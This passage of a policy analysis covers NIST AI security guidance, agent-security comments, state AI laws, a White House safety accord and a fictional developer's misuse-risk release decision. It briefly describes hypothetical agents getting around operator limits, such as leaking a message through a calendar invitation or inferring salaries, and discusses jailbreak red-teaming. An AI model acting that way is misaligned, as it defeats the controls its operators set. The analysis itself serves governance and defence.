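An overlay is the most detailed of the five forms. NIST is preparing a series of AI overlays, which it originally called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on 20 October 2026. The planned overlays cover five use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single agent, using several agents together, and developing AI systems.

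In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which shows what an entry would look like. The entry for each control records whether NIST's moderate baseline already includes it, which stage of the model's life it concerns, which assumptions about the company it rests on, how to adapt it, and which attack it counters. Under the entry for AC-6, on least privilege, the company should give users, services and models only the access they need for their tasks.

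For ten of the 11 sample controls in the outline's summary table, NIST planned to change only the explanatory discussion. For the other, RA-5 on vulnerability monitoring, it also planned to recommend values that SP 800-53 leaves each organisation to choose. It did not plan to reword any of the 11 requirements. If the finished overlays are similar, a company that already uses SP 800-53 will keep its controls and learn how to apply them to AI.

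A company that does not use SP 800-53 gains much less, because NIST assumes that the organisation has a working cybersecurity programme and has put the moderate baseline in place. That assumption also fits the developer of an advanced model less well than a business that uses a predictive model, since the advanced model's weights would probably raise the developer's system rating to high. NIST has asked for alternatives to the assumption and plans to revisit it.

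As NIST now describes them, the overlays would not solve the misuse problem. According to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, they will draw on AI 800-1 but focus on protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability. The ransomware customer compromised none of these at the AI company.

A drafter could try to extend an overlay to misuse, since NIST has invited suggestions for controls that SP 800-53 lacks. NIST's candidate controls for predictive AI include SI-15, which covers filtering a system's output. SP 800-53 presents this control mainly as a way to catch abnormal output after an attack on a program. A misuse overlay could extend it to filtering out working malware. The drafter would have to state in the overlay that the filter is meant to protect the public, or an assessor might test only whether it protects the company.

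There is no overlay to extend yet. NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 June. The project page, last updated on 20 October, listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

### A draft for a standards body

An agency can write a draft and offer it to a standards body instead of publishing final guidance. NIST has been piloting this approach since March 2025 with what it calls "zero drafts".

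NIST first asks the public which topics to choose, then publishes a concept paper. After more comments, it writes a full draft, revises it and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. The members of that body then control the text. If they take it up, NIST expects them to change it.

The first zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers what developers should tell the public about their models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026. Comments were due by 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). For the second pilot topic, the testing and evaluation of AI systems, NIST had only produced an outline.

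This is the only one of the five forms that can produce a voluntary consensus standard, the kind that the 1995 Act favours. It also pleased the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had strongly criticised AI 800-1. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, praised the process as thoughtful and inclusive. He asked NIST to build on ISO/IEC 42001 and model cards (short public summaries of a model), use less prescriptive language, and remove the requests for a model's size, algorithm types and training settings. The new form had dealt with the Chamber's complaint about process, but the argument about what companies should disclose continued.

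Zero drafts could help fairly soon with one part of misuse guidance, the public reports on misuse risk that AI 800-1 includes in its seventh objective. The second draft of AI 800-1 refers to political commitments for the form of these reports. If a standards body adopts the zero drafts' documentation templates, a later version could cite the templates instead and add only the items specific to misuse.

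The form suits the other gaps less well. NIST looks for topics that are mature enough to standardise, which for now rules out margins of safety and forecasts of a model's abilities. Its draft on testing will offer a general framework rather than focus on specific methods, which developers most lack. An open committee would also be a poor place to develop detailed tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because the details could help an attacker.

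### What commenters wanted for AI agents

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents. In the Federal Register (2026) notice, NIST listed its existing resources, including the AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile and AI 800-1. It also asked whether such frameworks needed extensions for agents, so the comments are useful evidence of which form of guidance companies and experts prefer.

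More than 930 organisations and individuals responded by the March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the docket for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Their paper, *Securing AI Agent Systems*, puts the number of substantive comments at over 80.

AI developers and cloud companies on their list include Google, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Okta also responded, as did JPMorgan Chase and Lockheed Martin. Trade associations included TechNet, SIIA and CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies. Research groups included the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a team at Princeton. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body that maintains rules for logging in across the internet, filed *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding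 Security Considerations* (2026). The California Privacy Protection Agency and the Japanese members of the ISO and IEC committee on AI also commented. The list omits at least one filing, the Future of Life Institute's *NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026).

Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position was to extend the existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft, CSET, Hitachi and two trade associations were among those who wanted NIST to write profiles or overlays for agents, based on the AI RMF, SP 800-53, the CSF and SP 800-218A. The Chamber wanted something similar in 2024, but the newer comments are more specific about the form the guidance should take.

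The finding deserves some caution because Wallsten and Oh Lam do not say how many commenters took this position, and the commenters are not a random sample. A company that already follows NIST's frameworks saves money if NIST extends them, and some commenters sell products that help others follow the frameworks. But CSET, a research centre with no obvious commercial interest, took the same view.

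NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) also reports widespread agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting for agents.

Extending a framework can still require a lot of new text. The same commenters generally thought that agents differ from both ordinary software and chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry group of advanced AI developers, notes that agents pose many of the risks of their underlying models and add others. A drafter can read these comments as support for keeping the structure of the existing frameworks, but not as evidence that their current contents are enough.

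### When an authorised agent causes harm

The clearest example of missing content concerns the word "incident". Nelson and colleagues take their definition of a cybersecurity incident from FISMA, a federal law on information security. An event is an incident if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority". It is also an incident if it violates, or threatens to violate, the law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable use policies.

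Anthropic argued that this definition does not fit an agent that causes harm while using permissions it really has. It gave three hypothetical cases:

- A user tells an agent to remove the past month's emails and a certain person's emails. The agent deletes both groups, but the user meant only the emails which that person had sent in the past month.
- An agent with no access to email gets a message out by editing the description of a calendar invitation.
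- An agent that may not use the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information.

In each case the agent had permission for every action it took, and no outsider was involved. Anthropic therefore thinks neither "without lawful authority" nor the three security properties describes what went wrong. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft also argued that FISMA and SP 800-61 do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

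The argument is strong on the first part of the definition but doesn't address the second. A company could easily have a policy that agents must not send messages or learn salaries, and an agent that got around it would arguably have caused an incident under SP 800-61. The email case is Anthropic's strongest, because the user's wording allowed what the agent did and no policy forbade it.

The second part also gives a developer grounds to record the ransomware case as an incident, because the customer broke the law. SP 800-61 would hardly prompt a developer to do this, because all seven of its examples are things an attacker does to someone's systems or accounts. Security staff who learned from those examples would probably not look for a harmful agent or customer.

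Anthropic wanted NIST to develop shared terms so that companies could describe such failures precisely and compare them. It did not ask for a rigid test, and it admitted that the answer will often depend on what the user intended.

### How the October 2026 guidance added a category

Seven months after those comments, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which shows how a drafter can add something new and still connect it to existing standards. It is a separate document, but it uses references much more systematically than AI 800-1 does.

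The section on preparation opens with a list of established security practices, with citations. The agencies then say that established practice does not cover agents' unpredictable behaviour and ability to act on their own. The recommendations follow, most with a code for the relevant CSF outcome. A company that organises its security work by the CSF can give each coded recommendation to the team that already handles that outcome.

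Eight of the ten recommendations under the first of the ten practices have CSF codes. Another cites only SP 800-61, and the last, on giving agents clear instructions, cites nothing. Readers can therefore see roughly where the agencies had no earlier text to build on. But a missing code might also be an oversight, so the agencies could have made this clearer by marking new recommendations as new.

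The codes show where each recommendation belongs, but they give less information than a careful crosswalk. Three of the eight recommendations have the same code, PR.IR-01, which covers a broad outcome on protecting networks from unauthorised access and use. A company that has met PR.IR-01 for its ordinary network may not have followed any of the three, so it still has to check each one.

The agencies then define a new category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent's uninstructed actions break the operator's explicit or implied limits. In a footnote, they quote SP 800-61's full definition of a cybersecurity incident and explain the difference. The target of a cybersecurity incident is a system or its information, whereas the source of a control incident is the AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's network can cause both at once, but one that makes an unauthorised payment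 could cause only a control incident.

The new definition fits two of Anthropic's three cases well, because the agents in the calendar and salary cases both got around limits their operators had set. The email case is still doubtful, because on one reading the user did tell the agent to delete the emails. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic's comments influenced the agencies.

A drafter of misuse guidance could copy this footnote's method almost exactly by quoting the existing definition, naming a realistic case it misses, and explaining how the old and new categories overlap. AI 800-1 could have included a similar note on why a security programme built on SP 800-37 can work perfectly while a customer misuses the model. The note would have taken one paragraph and given the Chamber a specific claim to dispute.

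### Standards take years and models change in months

An ISO standard commonly takes about three years from proposal to publication. Even the revision of a short one, ISO 31000, was still unfinished after 26 months.

The leading AI developers now release new models every few months, sometimes faster. A company that releases one every four months will release nine while a standard that takes three years is being written. Zero drafts are supposed to shorten the process, but NIST took 16 months from announcing the project to publishing its first full draft, and a standards body has yet to start its own work. Speed also conflicts with the project's aim of broad participation. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* reports that stakeholders want some standards "ASAP" and also want a very wide range of experts to help write them.

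If a drafter prescribes a method too early, companies may keep using it after it has stopped working. Suppose a drafter had told developers in 2026 to test their safeguards against a list of 500 known jailbreaks. Developers would soon train their models to resist all 500, and a perfect score would then be weak evidence that the safeguards could stop prompts that criminals invented in 2027. Companies could still cite the score to customers and courts. TechNet raised a similar worry in its comments on agents, warning that premature or rigid mandates could "freeze security approaches in place" before the field had found the best techniques, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

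If the drafter waits, every company makes up its own evaluation method. One developer might report that its model refused 99% of requests for malware, and another that a red team tried for two weeks to get malware from its model and failed. Even if both reports were true, a hospital choosing between the models could not tell which was safer. Anthropic also warned against fixing designs too early, but it complained that the industry has no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. It added that companies in regulated sectors need standard evaluation methods before they can make informed decisions about risk.

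Drafters can reduce both risks by separating the parts of the guidance that change at different speeds. Responsibilities and the order of the steps change slowly, so they can go in a profile or a formal standard. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 has been in force for eight years, and its basic process still works. Test methods belong in shorter NIST documents with review dates, and lists of test tasks or known jailbreaks belong in an online collection that NIST or an industry group can update monthly.

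NIST already does something like this for incident response. It left the second revision of SP 800-61 in place from August 2012 until April 2025. In the third revision, Nelson and colleagues explain that the details of responding to incidents now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one fixed publication to cover. They kept the general outcomes in the document and moved the links to detailed resources to a website. Users have to look in two places, and NIST staff have to keep the website up to date. NIST's remarks about resources on both of its overlay pages suggest that a drafter should not assume that staff time will be available.

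### Who gains from the chosen design

A drafter who chooses a method also affects competition. Wallsten and Oh Lam use the identity of AI agents as an example. Many commenters want each agent to have credentials that other systems can check, and several companies are promoting their own approach. If NIST chooses one, every other company has to build for it, and its designer gains a lasting advantage.

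Voluntary guidance can have this effect too. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers to include it in their conditions. A small company could then find it very hard to sell a product that is just as safe but works differently.

They do not think any single company can dictate the result at present, because the commenters work in many different parts of the industry. They name ACT, an association of app developers, as the only commenter to raise the problem directly. ACT warned NIST not to assume that every developer has the capacity of the largest companies. TechNet came close to the same point. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it wanted different ways of identifying agents to work together so that new companies would not be locked out.

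The choice among the five forms also affects which companies the guidance favours. An overlay is cheapest for companies that already have the SP 800-53 controls in place, and these are often large or work for the government. Extending existing frameworks, the most popular position among the commenters, therefore tends to favour established companies, even if the drafter never mentions a particular product. A completely new framework would also be expensive for a small company, so this objection isn't decisive, but it is a good reason to ask small developers what each form would cost them.

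Misuse guidance can favour a business model in the same way. If it treats monitoring customers' accounts as the normal safeguard, a company that sells access through its own servers can comply easily, while one that publishes its model's weights cannot. The second company may pose a greater risk, but the drafter should reach that conclusion by comparing the risks, not by describing the first company's safeguards as standard.

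Drafters should also consider what each commenter already sells or has built. Anthropic warned against locking in particular designs and recommended open, community-driven standards. That advice may well be right, but Anthropic has a stake in it because it created one such standard, the Model Context Protocol for connecting AI models to outside tools, which it later gave to the Linux Foundation.

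Before naming a design in the guidance, a drafter can write down the result the design is meant to achieve and look for another supplier's design that achieves it. If there is one, the guidance should state the result and give both designs as examples. If there isn't, the drafter should say so and keep AI 800-1's provision for substitute practices.

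## Apply the guidance in a company that already follows the standards

AI 800-1 is a draft of voluntary guidance, so a developer breaks no law merely by ignoring it. But the developer may still have to answer to a state attorney general, a customer, an insurer or a jury for how it handled misuse, and any of them could use the guidance against the developer.

### State laws that refer to standards

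SIIA (2024) warned that the first draft's practices might become compulsory, noting that policymakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado's new AI act. It also thought that the disclosures under Objective 7 could expose companies to lawsuits, which might make them hesitate to release models.

State legislatures have used standards more cautiously than that.

| Law | Who it covers | Role of standards | Status |
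|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The developer must publish how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Broadly the same developers | A similar published framework | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
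| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | Following the Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework, can support a defence | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 could support a defence | Repealed and replaced in 2026 |

SB 53 is the closest of these to AI 800-1. It requires a large developer to publish a frontier safety framework that covers its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and approach to standards. The developer chooses which standards to use. For example, a company could write that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for management and SP 800-53 for security, and that it has found no suitable standard for testing safeguards.

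The company should choose those words carefully, because SB 53 also requires it to comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Writing "we follow NIST AI 800-1" turns a voluntary draft into a legal commitment. It would be safer to name the second draft, list the practices the company follows and say where it uses substitutes.

The ransomware attack on the hospital would probably fall outside SB 53. The act deals with catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, and a criminal directed this one. A developer that limits its misuse programme to what California requires would therefore miss the case.

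SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal guidance document instead of the state's rules for reporting serious incidents, if California's Office of Emergency Services designates that document. The office may designate one whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A drafter who wants guidance to qualify should include firm reporting deadlines. California generally allows 15 days, while New York allows 72 hours.

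In Texas, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including testing and internal review. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. If NIST revises the Profile to match version 2.0 of the AI RMF, the conditions for the Texas defence will change without a vote by the Texas legislature, so a company should record which edition it followed and when.

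SIIA was right that legislators would use NIST's work. But none of these four laws requires a company to follow any specific practice from AI 800-1, and Colorado has dropped the provision that worried SIIA.

### Contracts, insurance and negligence suits

Buyers, insurers and courts may also hold a company to voluntary guidance, as Wallsten and Oh Lam expect. The simplest way is through a contract. If a hospital group buys access to a model and the contract says the developer will red-team its safeguards before each release, the developer owes the group those tests. An insurer can ask about the same practice on an application form, and may refuse to pay if the developer answered yes without doing the tests.

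In a negligence suit, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Its lawyers could ask why the company never tested its safeguards when a federal agency had recommended it. The company could reply that NIST never finished the guidance, or that it used another method that worked at least as well. The second reply is much stronger if the company recorded its reasons at the time, as AI 800-1 suggests for any substitute practice.

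Following the usual standards would help the company's defence but might not be enough. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most of the industry did not carry them. By the same reasoning, a jury could find that a whole industry tests its models too little.

Wallsten and Oh Lam are making a prediction, and they cite no judgment that depended on a NIST document. Lawsuits over AI are increasing. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no excuse. Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

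### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which some reports list as xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signers announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the agreement's four layers at length. The third column of this table adds a comparison with existing documents that is not in the Accord.

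| Layer | What the company promises | Closest existing provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking systems | Objectives 4 and 6 of the second draft; the October 2026 incident practices |
| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed | Internal audits under ISO/IEC 42001 |
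| 3 | Assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator | MEASURE 1.3 in the AI RMF |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors | GOVERN 2.3 in the AI RMF, in part |

The Accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies will also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

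None of these published commitments names an existing standard. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum, perhaps by borrowing from the documents in the table. Two small clues suggest where common standards might come from. First, NIST, NSA and CISA published their incident practices less than three weeks after the Accord, and those practices also recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. They build on the Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61, so a company could use the same two documents for its controls against uninstructed behaviour by agents. Second, Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If only the six signers ran such a body, its standards would fail OMB's test of balance and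 would not be voluntary consensus standards.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards for the auditors to apply, so an auditor who arrives early may be tempted to help write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that an audit firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Desai also objects that the Accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave these points undefined.

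The company also chooses and pays the auditor. By contrast, the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for the separate federal review don't depend on developers' money. Because the company sets the standard that the auditor uses, it can choose one that is easy to pass.

A signer could avoid much of this trouble by writing the criteria into the audit contract, for instance by requiring the auditor to ask for the documents that the second draft of AI 800-1 suggests under Practices 4.1, 4.2 and 5.1.

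### What developers publish and certify

The frontier safety frameworks that developers published before these laws and agreements used existing standards mainly for security. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentions the SSDF, SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 42001 in its section on protecting model weights. Google DeepMind's framework takes its security levels from a report by the research organisation RAND, which is not a formal standard. Both companies wrote their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, for which no standard existed.

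Several large developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one from Desai's firm, Schellman. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates that cover particular cloud services or products. A customer who buys a model through a cloud service might wrongly assume that the cloud company's certificate covers how another company trained the model.

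The most detailed evidence on the quality of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) compares AI developers' practice with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It proposes that a developer first state how much risk it will tolerate, then translate that into pairs of measurements. In each pair, one measurement tracks the danger (for example, a score on a hacking test) and the other tracks the safeguards (for example, how often a red team gets past them). When the danger measurement reaches a set level, the safeguard measurement must meet a set level of its own.

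Stelling, Murray and colleagues followed in December 2025 with *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, and for governance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 documents would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies stated a quantitative risk tolerance, said which capabilities would make them pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

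These scores rate documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. SaferAI had also proposed the approach behind the criteria, so a framework built on different principles would score lower even if it worked. The 52% could mean that the whole industry leaves out important practices or that the criteria require more than anyone can yet do. For quantitative tolerances, both are probably true. The scores are a year old, and SB 53 has since given large developers a legal reason to rewrite their frameworks.

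### One release decision

Larkfield is a fictional developer that sells a general-purpose model through its own website. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system and follows the SSDF when it builds software. Its next model writes much better code than the last one and can run programs by itself. Larkfield wants to release it in March 2027 and has to assess whether criminals could use it for ransomware attacks like the one on the hospital.

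Staff begin by sorting the records they have.

| Record | Source | Use in the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs and penetration tests for the servers that hold the weights | SSDF practices | Reuse as evidence for Objective 3 |
| Origin of the training data and checks for tampering | SSDF practices | Reuse |
| List of roles and approvals | ISO/IEC 42001 | Reuse, and name the person who accepts the remaining misuse risk |
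| Impact assessment that mentions "possible malware requests" | ISO/IEC 42001 | Extend into a threat profile with an attacker and the steps of an attack |
| Risk register | ISO/IEC 42001 | Extend with harm to the public |
| Channel for reporting software flaws | SSDF practices | Extend to jailbreaks and misuse |
| Incident plan | ISO/IEC 42001 | Extend to customers who misuse the model |
| Capability tests, an uplift study and red-team results for the new model | None | Create |
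| Risk tolerance for misuse, with a margin of safety | None | Create |

Completing the first three rows takes a few days, mostly spent checking that the records apply to the new model. Larkfield also checks the scope of its certificate, which covers the existing chat service and may not include a model that runs programs.

The extensions take longer. A risk register lists each risk with its likelihood, impact and owner. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft from October 2026, explains how a company can use its technical teams' registers as input to its overall view of risk. This would bring the misuse entry to senior management. But the draft relates technology risks to the company's own mission and business objectives, so Larkfield records the hospital's losses and its own in separate columns.

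Larkfield's incident plan covers near-misses, which the October 2026 incident practices define as events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not. Larkfield applies this definition to misuse. If a customer gets part of a working ransomware program before staff close the account, the company investigates as if an attack had followed.

Producing the missing records takes the most time and money. Larkfield's management first decides that the release may add no more than $10 million a year to expected ransomware losses, and writes this down before the test results arrive. The teams then produce four estimates.

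- Criminals will make about 2,000 serious attempts a year to get help from the model, judging by the accounts Larkfield closed last year.
- About 5% will get past the safeguards, because the red team succeeded in 30 of 600 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.3% to 6.7%.
- Monitoring will catch half of the successful ones before the criminal can use the result.
- Each remaining one raises the chance of a successful attack by 4 percentage points, according to an uplift study, but the true figure could be as high as 10. The average attack costs victims $3 million.

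The central estimate is 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.04 × $3 million, or $6 million a year. This is below the limit, so a manager who saw only this estimate would approve the release. With the higher figures for safeguards and uplift, the estimate is 2,000 × 0.067 × 0.5 × 0.10 × $3 million, or about $20 million a year.

Larkfield therefore considers a narrower release, in which only customers with a verified identity can let the model run programs. The team expects this to reduce serious attempts from 2,000 to 500 a year. The high estimate would then fall to about $5 million. Even if monitoring caught nothing, the estimate would be about $10 million, which is roughly the limit.

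The named manager approves the narrower release in writing, on the condition that Larkfield reviews the decision if it detects attempts at a rate of 500 a year. Larkfield assumes that it detects only half of all attempts, so that rate would mean 1,000 attempts a year, at which the high estimate would reach the limit. Larkfield will also repeat the red-team exercise when someone publishes a new jailbreak.

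The figures are invented, and real ones would be less tidy. The estimated number of attempts is the weakest because it depends on criminals the company knows little about, and identity verification may deter them less than the team expects. But a board committee or an outside auditor can see which estimate to challenge, whereas Larkfield's existing records would have shown only that it had a sound procedure for making the decision.

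In March, Larkfield also has to publish a report on the new model under California's SB 53, because its revenue and computing power exceed the act's thresholds. The report has to summarise Larkfield's assessments of catastrophic risks. Larkfield could leave out the ransomware estimate, since the expected losses fall far short of the act's definition of a catastrophe, but customers such as hospitals would have good reason to ask for it.

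### How to recognise a programme that has gone wrong

An outsider can spot the commonest failures from a few documents.

| Failure | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company offers a certificate as proof that a model is safe | Sales material shows the ISO/IEC 42001 logo next to claims about the model | The certificate's scope, and test results for this model |
| The company never states a risk tolerance | Documents call the remaining risk "acceptable" or "low" without a limit | The limit, its date and who approved it |
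| The company has policies but no test results | The framework says what the company "will" evaluate, with no scores or dates | The latest results, the exact model version and whether its safeguards were on |
| The outside audit is too narrow | The report covers the security of the weights but not misuse by customers | The list of what the auditor left out |

Staff can cause the first failure without meaning to mislead anyone. A salesperson who hears that the company "passed its AI audit" may tell a hospital that the model passed. Desai warns that customers may similarly mistake a narrow audit for a broader endorsement of the system. In California, SB 53 also makes it illegal for developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

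A missing tolerance is harder to notice because the rest of the file may look complete. Checking the date when management set the tolerance helps. If management set it after the test results came in, and the result falls just under it, management may have chosen the tolerance to fit the result. Larkfield could have avoided the second, narrower release by raising its tolerance to $25 million, and a reader who saw only the final document would not have known.

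A company may also have test results that are useless. It may have tested the model before giving it tools to run programs, or used a red team that had two days and no experience with malware. Auditors can quickly check for the first problem by comparing the version number in the test report with the version on sale.
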